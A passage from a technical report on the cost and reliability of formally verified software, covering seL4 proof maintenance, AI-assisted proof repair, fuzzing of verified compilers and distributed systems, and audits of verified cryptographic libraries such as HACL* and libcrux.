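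A kernel is therefore verified only for a particular combination of processor, board and options. In 2024, McInerney counted proofs for 18 of 32 configurations. Since then, the project has automated much of the work of moving the proofs to new boards, and its roadmap lists verification support for all of its Arm platforms. Supporting a new board is easier than supporting a new processor architecture because much of the proof stays the same.

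Over the same period, the proof base has grown much faster than the kernel. It had 200,000 lines in 2009 and about 500,000 in 2016. By March 2026, Heiser put it at well over a million, for a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines. Most of this growth probably comes from proving more properties and covering more processors. All of these proofs need maintenance, so even one that took little effort to write can add work to later changes. When seL4 gained a capability for sending software-generated interrupts in 2025, its developers had to update the access-control and information-flow proofs as well as the correctness proof.

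### Keeping proofs valid from day to day

seL4 has an automated system that rechecks the proofs after every change to the code and shows which parts have broken. The seL4 project also runs hundreds of ordinary tests for each change. These cover code outside the proof, and they can expose mistakes in new code before anyone spends time verifying it.

New features start on experimental branches or in unverified configurations. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Project Roadmap*, they can enter the main branch only if they are verified or don't affect the verified configurations. This keeps the proof valid, but users may have to choose between the proof and a new feature for years, as they did with MCS.

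The speed of proof checking affects how people work. In his 2016 talk, Klein quoted a colleague who estimated having spent weeks waiting for Isabelle over the years, and who would temporarily give up soundness for a faster response while editing. That is reasonable during development if a full check runs before release. Some projects leave the full check out of their normal build. The cryptographic library libcrux, for example, skips the proofs by default.

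Finding the right lemma is another problem. In 2016 the proof base contained 22,000 stated lemmas in 500 files. Klein reported that another colleague thought learning Isabelle was easy and learning about microkernels was not too bad, but finding one's way around half a million lines of proof was hard. This makes it expensive to replace someone who leaves.

Changes to the tools can also break proofs, even when the verified program stays the same. In March 2022, for example, seL4's developers were editing proofs to work with a new release of Isabelle. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, changes faster. *Lean Refactor* (2026) describes weekly releases that often rename definitions and theorems or break imports, so projects pin an exact version. This postpones the repairs but makes the eventual upgrade larger.

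Postponing maintenance too long can make a result unusable. The upper bounds on seL4's running time, first published in 2011, relied on an analysis tool called Chronos. Sillitoe reports that by about 2017 nobody could reproduce the analysis, because Chronos had no maintainer and there was no reliable data on how long processor instructions took. The kernel had also changed considerably. Researchers are now rebuilding the analysis for RISC-V, almost from scratch.

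Good design can reduce this work. The seL4 project is separating the parts of its proofs that depend on the processor from those that don't, so that one repair can work for several architectures. Rob Sison is working on a proof that programs cannot leak information through timing. He reports in the 2026 summit abstracts that his group's earlier approach broke many of seL4's existing correctness proofs, and that redesigning the approach removed the main cause.

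### Repairing proofs, by people and by AI

Researchers have developed methods that repair some broken proofs without AI. One method applies when a programmer replaces a data type with an equivalent one, such as a different representation of the same numbers. If functions can convert between the two types without losing information, a tool can use them to translate the old proofs. *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences* (2026) is part of this work. Such a method would not have solved the problem with reply capabilities, because that change made some of the old statements false.

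Many breakages have simpler causes. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tests whether Lean proofs still work after refactoring, which reorganises a program without changing what it does. In 139 cases, the failure fitted one of three templates for a mechanical repair, each of which adds the name of a new helper function to a proof step. These repairs fixed 109 of the proofs, with a median change of two tokens on one line.

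Among proofs of 10 to 30 lines, those written by language models survived 43.0% of the program variants, compared with 10.8% for the benchmark's reference proofs. Proof length did not explain the difference. When proofs broke in a way that fitted a template, the mechanical edit repaired only 58 of 85 of the models' proofs, compared with 51 of 54 reference proofs. The experiment is useful evidence about routine edits, but it leaves out changes that alter what a program does.

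*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a more demanding case. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that reclaims memory no longer in use. It groups objects by age so that it can collect the young ones more often. The original proof did not cover programs that modify existing objects, which can make an old object point to a younger one. The collector has to record such pointers, or it could reclaim a young object that an old one still needs.

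People began strengthening CertiGC's code, specification and proof by hand, and later used AI agents to complete the work. The report describes this as supervised maintenance in which the proof checker guided the agents, rather than autonomous proof. This was a real change to a substantial C program, but it is a single project, and experts supervised it throughout.

When what a program should do changes, its specification must change too, and AI agents are less reliable at that. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested agents on resolving real issues in Python projects and proving their fixes correct. Agents given a correct specification succeeded much more often than unaided agents. Those that wrote their own did no better than unaided ones, because their specifications missed some of the behaviour that the issue called for.

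There is much less evidence on how well AI repairs proofs than on how well it writes them the first time. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports a system that proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. That system is given statements that people have already got right and has to find proofs of them. After a change like the one for reply capabilities, someone first has to work out which statements are still true. Work such as *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) addresses repair directly, but there is still no record of AI repair costs by kind of change comparable to the one for seL4.

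Frequent tool releases may also limit what agents can do. *Lean Refactor* points out that most language models' knowledge lags behind current versions of Lean and Mathlib. An agent may then waste time on a repair that would have worked a few months earlier.

### A yearly estimate for a 10,000-line system

The seL4 figures allow a rough estimate of the maintenance burden without AI. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, the first proof of a 10,000-line system would take about 12.6 person-years. Suppose that its programmers add or modify 10% of the code each year. The yearly burden is then:

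first-proof effort × share of code changed × cost factor

The cost factor is the share of the original proof effort that a change requires, divided by the share of the code that it affects. It was about 0.65 (32% divided by 49%) for interrupts, page tables and address spaces, and at least 3.4 (17% divided by 5%) for reply capabilities. The table also includes a mixture in which 90% of the changed code has the lower factor and 10% has the higher one.

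| Kind of change | 5% of code a year | 10% of code a year | 20% of code a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features that mostly leave old invariants alone | 0.4 person-years | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Mixture | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Changes to central invariants | 2.1 | 4.3 | 8.6 |

The most important assumption is the kind of change, which alters the result fivefold at any given rate of change and is difficult to predict. A team can get its rate of change from its version history before verifying anything, but it may not discover that an edit breaks a central invariant until someone attempts the proof.

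For fast-changing software, the rate of change also becomes decisive. If half the code changed each year, the mixture would take about 5.8 person-years of work a year, nearly half the effort of the first proof. seL4 is a favourable case because its code has grown by only about 15% to 40% since 2009, although that range leaves out lines the team rewrote.

The estimate covers a single configuration and excludes tool upgrades. It also assumes that both of seL4's refinement proofs would need repair in the same proportion, which may make the estimate too high, because most of the invariants are in the first proof.

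AI could reduce the repair work considerably, but how much depends on which repairs it can do. With 10% of the code changing each year, the mixture of changes takes 1.2 person-years of work. Changes to central invariants account for more than a third of that. Even if agents handled every other repair with no human effort, about 0.4 person-years of the hardest work would remain.

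## Bug hunts: testing and fuzzing software that has been proved correct

Proofs are expensive to write and maintain, so it matters how many bugs remain in proved software. Researchers have looked for bugs in a verified compiler, three distributed systems and a compression library, and the seL4 team has tested its kernel for years. A common method is fuzzing, which runs a program on very many generated inputs to try to make it fail. All of these systems had bugs, but nobody found proved code that violated its specification.

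### Random programs against CompCert

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten unverified compilers, including GCC, LLVM and five commercial products. They wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums these printed. If two compilers agreed and a third did not, the third was probably wrong.

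This comparison works only if every test program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which a compiler may do anything. It leaves another 52 choices to the compiler, such as the order of evaluating a function's arguments. Csmith analyses each program while generating it and discards fragments whose result could depend on either. Where analysis is not enough, it adds a run-time check, such as one that forces an array index into range.

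In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler the team tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code for others.

The first wrong-code bug in CompCert involved a function that returns the value of −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. The compiled code returned 0, apparently because CompCert treated both numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five others were in an unproved part of the front end, which reads the source code and works out its types. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover C's implicit conversions between number types.

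Two more bugs came from a gap in a specification. For functions that needed a lot of stack memory, CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction with an offset of −44,432, which does not fit into the instruction's 16-bit field. The proof did not rule this out because the formal description of the PowerPC set no limit on the offset. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

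A compiler translates and optimises a program in a series of passes between the front end and the final output. In CompCert, these passes have been proved correct. Yang and colleagues designed Csmith mainly to test such passes, and they found bugs there in every other compiler they tested but none in CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code bugs, despite spending about six years of processor time on the search.

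The experiment was limited to Csmith's programs, which contained no floating-point numbers, strings, dynamic memory, unions, recursion or function pointers. Comparing outputs also can't expose a mistake that all the compilers share, although the team never saw even two unrelated compilers print the same wrong result.

The study's survey of compiler versions also makes CompCert's record look less exceptional, because intensive testing had brought an ordinary compiler close to it on random programs. LLVM 2.8, whose developers had by then fixed dozens of the reported bugs, generated wrong code for only about two in a million of these programs.

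John Regehr, one of Csmith's designers, later ran a million programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1. The second run made heavy use of inlining, a new optimisation that copies a function's body into the places that call it. CompCert produced no wrong code in either run. GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, were almost as good with their optimisers off. GCC miscompiled one program in the first run, and neither compiler miscompiled any in the second. Regehr argued in favour of CompCert that it generates better code than GCC and Clang do without optimisation. With their optimisers on, he expected them to miscompile a few programs in every million.

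Xavier Leroy, CompCert's main developer, replied that Csmith had exposed several missing cases in the new support for 64-bit integers, which made the compiler stop with an internal error. These errors do not contradict CompCert's theorem, which covers only compilations that succeed.

### CompCert's later bugs

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, went through the bugs that people had found in CompCert and two of its offshoots. None was in the proved parts. Most were in the last stage, where unproved code expands complex operations into processor instructions and prints them as text. Here are four of the bugs they describe:

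| Part | Bug | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Used the wrong one of two variables with the same name when computing a size | An array of 3 bytes instead of 4 |
| Expansion of memory copying | Wrong test for whether two operands use the same register | Silent wrong code on four processor families |
| Printing of instructions | Operands of a rare multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order | Wrong instruction, accepted by the assembler |
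| Description of the processor | Incomplete lists of the registers that some operations overwrite | None so far |

The incomplete register lists were harmless only by luck. Some operations overwrite the register that holds a function's return address, but CompCert's processor description did not mention this. As an optimisation, many compilers do not save the return address in functions that call no other functions. If someone had added this optimisation to CompCert for the affected processors, they could have proved it correct, and the compiler would still have generated functions that return to the wrong place.

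Monniaux and Boulmé attribute most of these bugs to ordinary causes, such as tedious code with many cases and no systematic tests. They found no bugs in the translation of CompCert from Rocq into OCaml, the language it runs in, or in the axioms that connect the two. Academic researchers have worked hard to remove both from the trusted computing base, but Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that this is the most urgent need.

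More recent bug reports mostly fit the same pattern of errors in unproved code. AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, reported in its release notes *CompCert 3.3* (2018) that the compiler had generated wrong code for unions containing several bit fields (groups of bits packed into one machine word). Optional, unproved code handled bit fields at the time, and the developers have since extended the proof to cover them. The early 2026 notes, *CompCert 3.17*, list fixes to the handling of switch statements and to calculations done during compilation, both in the unproved front end. They also list a fix for the use of addressing modes that 64-bit Arm processors do not support.

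*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes control software for nuclear plants that uses no CompCert extension that lacks a proof. It also repeats the common claim, also made by Monniaux and Boulmé, that CompCert has orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. Counts of reported bugs can't support such a large ratio by themselves, because GCC and LLVM have much more code and far more users to report problems. In random testing, LLVM 2.8 came close behind CompCert.

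Ordinary compilers still have bugs in the stages that CompCert's proof covers. In a 72-hour campaign, *FeatureFuzz* (2026) found 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 26 of them in the middle part of the compilers. The bugs were crashes, failed internal checks and similar faults in the compilers themselves, so they are not directly comparable with CompCert's record on generating wrong code.

Testing can also check the formal definition of C on which CompCert's theorem depends. In *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C*, Campbell turned the definition into a program that can run C code, so that people can test the definition with existing test suites.

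### Three verified distributed systems

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Chapar is a verified store that keeps copies of data on several servers. It guarantees causal consistency, which means anyone who sees the effect of an update also sees the update itself. The researchers read the source code and specifications, ran the systems under simulated network and disk faults, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

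They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Verdi | Chapar | IronFleet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Specification | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Proved protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 11 shim bugs could make a server crash or hang. Five involved communication, three involved the disk, and three involved limits on resources such as memory or packet size. IronFleet had the fewest unproved components of the three systems, which may explain why the researchers found no shim bugs in it.

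#### A request that arrives in pieces

Verdi's clients send requests over TCP, a protocol that delivers bytes in order but does not mark where one message ends and the next begins. If a client sends "PUT colour blue", the network may deliver "PUT col" first. The server's shim calls an operating-system function named recv, which returns whatever has arrived. The shim treats this fragment as the whole request and tries to interpret it, which raises an exception and crashes the server.

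The fix is to buffer incoming data until the request is complete. The problem is outside Verdi's proof, which covers only what the server does with complete requests. Ordinary testing can easily miss it too, since short requests usually arrive in one piece.

Other shim bugs destroyed data. Verdi saved a snapshot of its state to disk after every 1,000 events, but erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

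#### A build tool that accepted false programs

The most serious of the tool bugs was in NuBuild, the program that ran Dafny on IronFleet's source files and compiled those that passed. It failed in this way:

1. Dafny handed proof obligations to Z3, an automatic solver. The copy of Z3 that came with IronFleet could not start, because its developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.
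2. Dafny printed a summary reporting zero errors, since it counted only proofs that the solver had rejected. It then printed a second message reporting that the solver had died.
3. NuBuild searched the output for the summary, found zero errors and stopped reading.
4. NuBuild compiled the program without a warning, even if the program asserted something false.

The fix was to check first whether the solver had stopped unexpectedly. Running out of memory could also trigger the bug, and because NuBuild could spread its work over many machines, a few files might have passed unchecked while the rest were checked properly.

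Testers have since fuzzed verification tools too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes fuzzing Dafny's verifier and compiler, as well as commercial tools that check whether a hardware design matches a C program. Testers found soundness bugs in several of the hardware tools. A bug in the Dafny compiler can be especially hard to notice, because the source code is correct and its proof is valid. Fuzzing also led to fifty fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. Frama-C in turn exposed bugs in Csmith, which had generated programs with undefined behaviour despite being designed to avoid it.

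#### A disputed specification

IronFleet's servers recognise repeated requests and execute each only once. A client that receives no answer has to send its request again, and if the request is to add one to a counter, executing it twice gives the wrong total. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, and Dafny still accepted the program because the specification did not require the feature.

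IronFleet's developers said they already knew that requests could be executed more than once and did not consider this a bug. They argued that the consistency property they had proved does not rule out repeated execution, and that the application could filter out duplicates. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Under either definition, someone who assumes that IronFleet executes each request only once could build a faulty application on it.

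*Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, mentions similar problems in FSCQ, a verified file system. FSCQ's specification for one operation that writes data to disk did not match what some users expected, and the code connecting it to the operating system had bugs.

#### The testing kit

Fonseca and colleagues turned their methods into a testing kit called PK, which concentrates on the verification boundary:

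- For shims, small test programs connect directly to Verdi's shim without the proved code. They check that messages arrive intact and that the log survives a restart. Meanwhile a fuzzer duplicates or reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and makes system calls fail.
- For specifications, the kit randomly disables parts of the program and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be too weak.
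- For verification tools, the kit creates situations in which verification ought to fail and checks that the tool reports the failure.

The kit, PK, detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses Verdi's stack overflow, a faulty check in one of Chapar's example clients, and Dafny's false report of success after an interruption. The team built PK from these same bugs, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on another system. Testing specifications can also be slow. For one IronFleet function, PK needed an average of 8,015 attempts to find a damaged version that passed.

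#### The comparison with unproved systems

To see what the proofs might have prevented, the researchers examined a year of bug reports for four widely used distributed systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols that keep the servers consistent, and each system had at least one of these. The lack of such bugs in the verified systems is therefore notable, although those systems were small research prototypes with few users to report problems.

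Only about 2% of these bugs were in the protocol, while 70% were in storage on individual servers or in management tools. A company that verified only the protocol would remove some of the hardest bugs to find, but most of the bugs its users report would remain.

### lean-zip: a library that AI wrote and proved

lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, written in Lean. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, ran the experiment that produced it. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, reports that the work was done by Claude, a general-purpose model with no special training in proving theorems, and that it needed little human guidance.

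The work had four stages. Claude first wrote a readable version of the zlib format in Lean, including DEFLATE, its compression method. This version then passed zlib's existing tests. Next, Claude stated and proved theorems about it. The fourth stage, writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the first, was still in progress in February 2026.

The main theorem is that if lean-zip compresses data into the zlib format and then decompresses the result, it returns exactly the original data. This holds at any compression level for data smaller than one gibibyte (2^30 bytes). De Moura explains the size limit as a by-product of Claude's proof, which relied on a fixed budget of steps, known as fuel. The limit ensures that the budget is large enough. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have found a way to remove the limit.

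A month later, de Moura (2026) summed up the result in a set of slides, *Lean*, as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." This is easy to misread. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the main theorem, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that other programs can read lean-zip's output. Evidence for that has to come from the tests or from other theorems. The main theorem also covers decompression only for data that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker can supply other data.

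#### The fuzzing campaign

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 blog post by kirancodes, describes an attempt to break lean-zip with a Claude agent. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn about the proofs and give up early. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, targeting compression, two decompression formats and three kinds of archive. It also used several tools that detect memory errors and wrote 48 test files by hand, modelled on past attacks against zlib.

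After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find two other bugs.

The more serious bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2^64 − 1. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into the array, overwriting the memory beyond it. When kirancodes published the post, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

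The second bug let an attacker crash lean-zip with a 156-byte ZIP file. A ZIP file records the size of each item it contains. lean-zip's archive parser passed this number to the function that reads from disk without comparing it with the size of the ZIP file. A recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory. The standard unzip program checks the number first.

The archive parser in lean-zip didn't validate the size given in a ZIP file, so a malicious file could trigger both bugs. A very large size exhausted memory, and the largest possible size caused the overflow. Validating the size would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the overflow.

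#### Why neither bug contradicts the theorem

The main theorem in lean-zip is about two functions, one that compresses an array of bytes and one that decompresses it. The archive parser is separate code, and lean-zip has no theorems about it. A program can therefore crash while reading an archive even if both functions are correct.

The runtime bug is more worrying in principle, because the compiled versions of the proved functions also depend on the runtime. In Lean's logic, creating an array always works, and the theorem applies to the running program only if the runtime behaves the same way. In this case the safety margin is wide, because the theorem covers data of up to a gibibyte, while the overflow requires a size within 24 bytes of 2^64.

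The fuzzing campaign is good evidence that compiled Lean code is memory-safe apart from its runtime, but only limited evidence that lean-zip is functionally correct. Lean's design prevents most memory errors whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about the program, so their absence gives the proofs only limited support. Most of the fuzzing fed files to decompressors and archive readers, and the main theorem doesn't cover arbitrary files. The tools that kirancodes describes mainly detect crashes and invalid memory access, so they might have missed a decompressor that quietly returned the wrong data.

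### Testing and using seL4

seL4's evidence comes from years of use and testing. According to seL4, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. Nobody has found an integrity defect there since the integrity proof either. Besides covering unproved code, the project's tests check whether the specification matches what the developers intended.

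These tests and deployments have exposed defects in unverified configurations, including those for several processor cores and virtual machines on 64-bit x86. The team has also found small defects in every class of unproved code that the verified configurations use, such as start-up code and code that relies on assumptions about the hardware or compiler.

At least one defect in that unproved code was serious. The release notes for version 16.0.0 (seL4, July 2026) describe a critical bug that affected all earlier versions on some 32-bit Arm configurations, including verified ones. A program could ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer mapped to an address. The kernel did not check for this, so the processor raised a fault inside the kernel and the whole system crashed. The bug showed that the proofs' assumption about cache management was false.

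An attacker needed certain rights over memory to exploit the bug, and systems built with seL4's two standard frameworks do not give their components those rights. Still, the bug had survived years of deployment and testing. The release also fixed a less serious fault that let virtual machines overwrite each other's value in one processor register, again because of code that the proofs assume is correct.

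A worse bug affected only unverified configurations for 64-bit x86. A malicious virtual machine, working with the program that manages it, could run any code with the kernel's full privileges. According to the release notes, the proofs for mixed-criticality systems also exposed a number of the other problems fixed in this version. In those cases, trying to verify existing code revealed bugs that testing had missed.

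### How much a failed search proves

In all of these cases, the bugs turned up outside the proved code:

| System | Bugs in proved code | Bugs elsewhere | Comparable code without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2011 | None | 6 in the front end, 2 in the processor description, a few crashes | The same tests found wrong code in ten other compilers |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, 2017 | None | 16 | Users reported 12 protocol bugs in four other systems in a year |
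| lean-zip, 2026 | No memory errors | 2 | None tested |
| seL4, 2009–2026 | None reported | Several, some critical | Unverified configurations of seL4 have had defects |

A single test run that finds no bugs is weak evidence that there are none. Suppose a compiler miscompiles a fraction p of all random programs. The chance that it handles n of them correctly is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). A compiler that fails on three programs in a million would therefore still pass a test of a million programs about 5% of the time. At two failures in a million, the rate for LLVM 2.8, it would pass about one time in seven. So one of Regehr's runs alone can't distinguish CompCert from a well-tested ordinary compiler.

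More runs help only with the kinds of input the fuzzer generates. The overflow in Lean's runtime occurs for 24 of the 2^64 possible sizes, so someone choosing sizes uniformly at random would need about 8 × 10^17 attempts to hit one. The bug was found because people and tools that look for security holes try extreme values first. A bug triggered by equally rare but unremarkable values could easily have gone undetected in 105 million runs, whereas a proof would cover those values too.

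Finding no bugs in proved code means more when the same search finds bugs in similar code without a proof. The Csmith study has the best comparison of this kind. The seL4 comparison is useful because the same team wrote the verified and unverified configurations, so the difference is harder to attribute to the programmers' skill. However, the unverified features may also be more complex, and the defect counts come from the project itself. Fuzzing an unproved compression library written in Lean would show how much of lean-zip's good result was due to the language.

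There is also reason to expect few bugs in proved code, even before testing it. Fonseca and colleagues point out that such code can violate a proved property only if the program contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it, whereas in ordinary software a single mistake is enough.

This protection is weaker when one misunderstanding can cause both mistakes. A developer who doesn't know that an instruction overwrites a certain register may omit that effect from the processor description and then write an optimisation that relies on the register keeping its value. Neither the proof nor a review by someone with the same belief would reveal the problem, but running the compiled program might. Monniaux and Boulmé therefore think CompCert's priority should be to check its description of each processor against the real one.

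## Audits and field reports from verified cryptography and protocols

Verified code in cryptographic libraries reaches far more users than research prototypes do, so the libraries' bug reports and audits give a better idea of what goes wrong after deployment.

### Nine years of HACL*

HACL* is a cryptographic library that researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University wrote in F* and proved memory-safe and functionally correct. Compilers turn the F* source into C and assembly, which runs in Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python, among other products. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who helped write HACL*, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that 245,000 lines of verified source generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines are unproved C stubs, some of which handle differences between platforms.

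In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. Bugs in the stubs were more common. Typically, a user ran the library on a platform the developers had not tested and found a mistake in endianness, the order in which a machine stores the bytes of a number. The stubs have about 1.3% as many lines as the generated code, yet they account for most of the bugs Bhargavan describes. He gives no exact count, and as a co-author he has an interest in the result, but the engineers who maintain Firefox and Linux have also reviewed and tested this code for years.

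The proofs rule out some mistakes that tests rarely catch. Cryptographic code stores a large number as several 64-bit words, and an addition in one word can carry into the next. If a routine drops the carry only when all 64 bits of a particular word are ones, random inputs will trigger the bug about once in 2^64 attempts. Bhargavan lists missed carries as a typical correctness bug in libraries such as OpenSSL.

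HACL* came out of Project Everest, which Microsoft Research started in 2016 with a five-year plan and 25 people signed up for varying degrees of involvement. *Project Everest* (Project Everest Team, 2025) doesn't give the total effort in person-years, but it shows that a large team can keep 1.3 million lines of F* verified, with a solver discharging about 622,000 proof obligations in a two-hour build.

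The HACL* library has 1.8 lines of source for each line of generated code. This isn't comparable with seL4's ratio of 23, because HACL*'s source includes the program and its specification as well as the proof, and because its developers often prove one generic routine and generate several specialised versions from it.

### Thirteen findings in libcrux and hpke-rs

Bhargavan also co-founded Cryspen, which develops the Rust cryptographic library libcrux. Some of libcrux is HACL* code translated into Rust. For newer algorithms, Cryspen writes the Rust code directly, then translates it into F* with a tool called hax to verify it. These include ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signing messages, which are new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. A companion library, hpke-rs, implements a standard for encrypting messages to a public key.

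In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi, who runs the consultancy Symbolic Software, began publishing an audit of both libraries. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, eventually listed thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. (The paper's final version refers to CE Labs, because, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), the company spun off its cryptographic engineering under that name in June.) Nine were in unproved code and four in specifications or proofs:

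| Location | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved: substitute for an Arm instruction | Wrong arguments | Wrong keys and invalid signatures on some machines |
| Unproved: code for different processors | Wrong byte order | Decryption failures in Signal, the messaging app |
| Unproved: hpke-rs key exchange | No check for an all-zero shared secret | An attacker can make session keys predictable |
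| Unproved: hpke-rs message counter | Counter too small | Reuse of values that encryption may use only once |
| Unproved: AES-GCM wrapper | Discarded error message | One malformed message crashes the program |
| Unproved: Ed25519 key generation | Some bits of the seed fixed too early | 251 random bits instead of 256 |
| Unproved: ECDSA signatures | Two valid forms of each signature | Confusion in systems that use signatures as identifiers |
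| Unproved: ML-DSA verifier | Wrong constant | A required check never takes effect |
| Unproved: ML-DSA verifier | Missing bounds check | Departure from the standard |
| Specification: ML-KEM decompression | Wrong constant | Specification wrong, code right |
| Specification: ML-KEM encryption | Missing step | Specification wrong, code right |
| Proof: ML-KEM serialization | False lemma | Proof invalid |
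| Specification: ML-DSA multiplication | Wrong definition | Proofs about code for Intel's AVX2 instructions invalid |

Filippo Valsorda, another cryptographer, had reported the Arm problem in November 2025, after the same seed produced different public keys on two kinds of machine. On processors without a particular Arm instruction, libcrux used substitute code that computed wrong SHA-3 digests. The security advisory in GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) describes this code as unverified. Running the library on both kinds of machine and comparing the results would have exposed the bug.

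The hpke-rs counter is more dangerous in principle. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) explains that the counter has 32 bits, while the standard allows up to 2^96 − 1 messages. In the version that users run, the counter silently returns to zero after 4,294,967,296 messages under one key. The encryption then reuses values that must never repeat, and an attacker can recover messages or forge new ones. At 1,000 messages a second this would take about 50 days, so the bug threatens a busy server with long-lived keys much more than an ordinary conversation.

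Some of the other findings are minor. Symbolic Software acknowledges that losing five random bits out of 256 doesn't make a key practical to guess. The two forms of an ECDSA signature matter to Bitcoin and to programs that use signatures to recognise duplicates, but both are valid under the general ECDSA standard.

### A wrong constant in the ML-KEM specification

ML-KEM shortens its messages by rounding. Each number in a message lies between 0 and 3,328, and compression replaces it with a d-bit number, where d is 1, 4, 5, 10 or 11 depending on the data and the security level. Decompression converts a compressed number x to the whole number nearest to 3,329 × x / 2^d.

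To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program can add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the fraction. Compression divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. Decompression divides by 2^d and should add 2^(d−1). Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports that libcrux's specification added 1,664 in both places. For d = 4, the divisor is 16 and the right constant is 8:

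| Compressed number | Standard | libcrux's specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 + 8) / 16, which rounds down to 0 | (0 + 1,664) / 16 = 104 |
| 1 | (3,329 + 8) / 16, which rounds down to 208 | (3,329 + 1,664) / 16, which rounds down to 312 |

The Rust code used the right constant. Users therefore got correct results from code that did not match its own specification.

Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error by claiming that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input for all five values of d. This is true when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10. When d is 11, the correct constant is 1,024, which is close enough to the specification's 1,664 that only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs give a different result, and 0 still decompresses to 0.

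F* would normally expose such a mismatch, because nobody can prove that correct code satisfies an incorrect specification. But the F* module that links ML-KEM's encryption code to the specification was on ADMIT_MODULES, a list of modules whose proofs the build accepted without checking. The error had been in the specification since its first version in August 2024.

The missing step in the encryption specification went unnoticed for the same reason. ML-KEM does some of its arithmetic in a transformed representation and has to convert the result back before adding untransformed values to it. The specification omitted this conversion in one place, although the Rust code performed it and a comment beside the code described it correctly.

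Symbolic Software warns that even complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definitions. That is unlikely in these two cases because the code didn't match those definitions, so anyone who tried to finish the proofs would have failed and then probably discovered the errors.

### Proofs that the build skipped by default

A different default setting hid the false lemma. The function it concerns reads 12-bit numbers (0 to 4,095) from a sequence of bytes, but the lemma bounds each result to a single bit. A developer had apparently copied it from the function for one-bit numbers and forgotten to change the bound.

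The build ran as follows:

1. A setting named VERIFY_SLOW_MODULES was "no" unless someone changed it.
2. With this setting, the build added every module on a list of slow ones to ADMIT_MODULES. The module with the false lemma was among them.
3. F* accepted the solver's part of each proof in that module without running the solver.
4. The script that should have proved the lemma detected this mode and admitted every remaining goal.

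Symbolic Software found no automated job in the repository that switched the setting to "yes". Yet Cryspen's table of verification results marked the module as proved correct, although the source file's header described it as "lax", meaning F* had checked its types but not its proofs.

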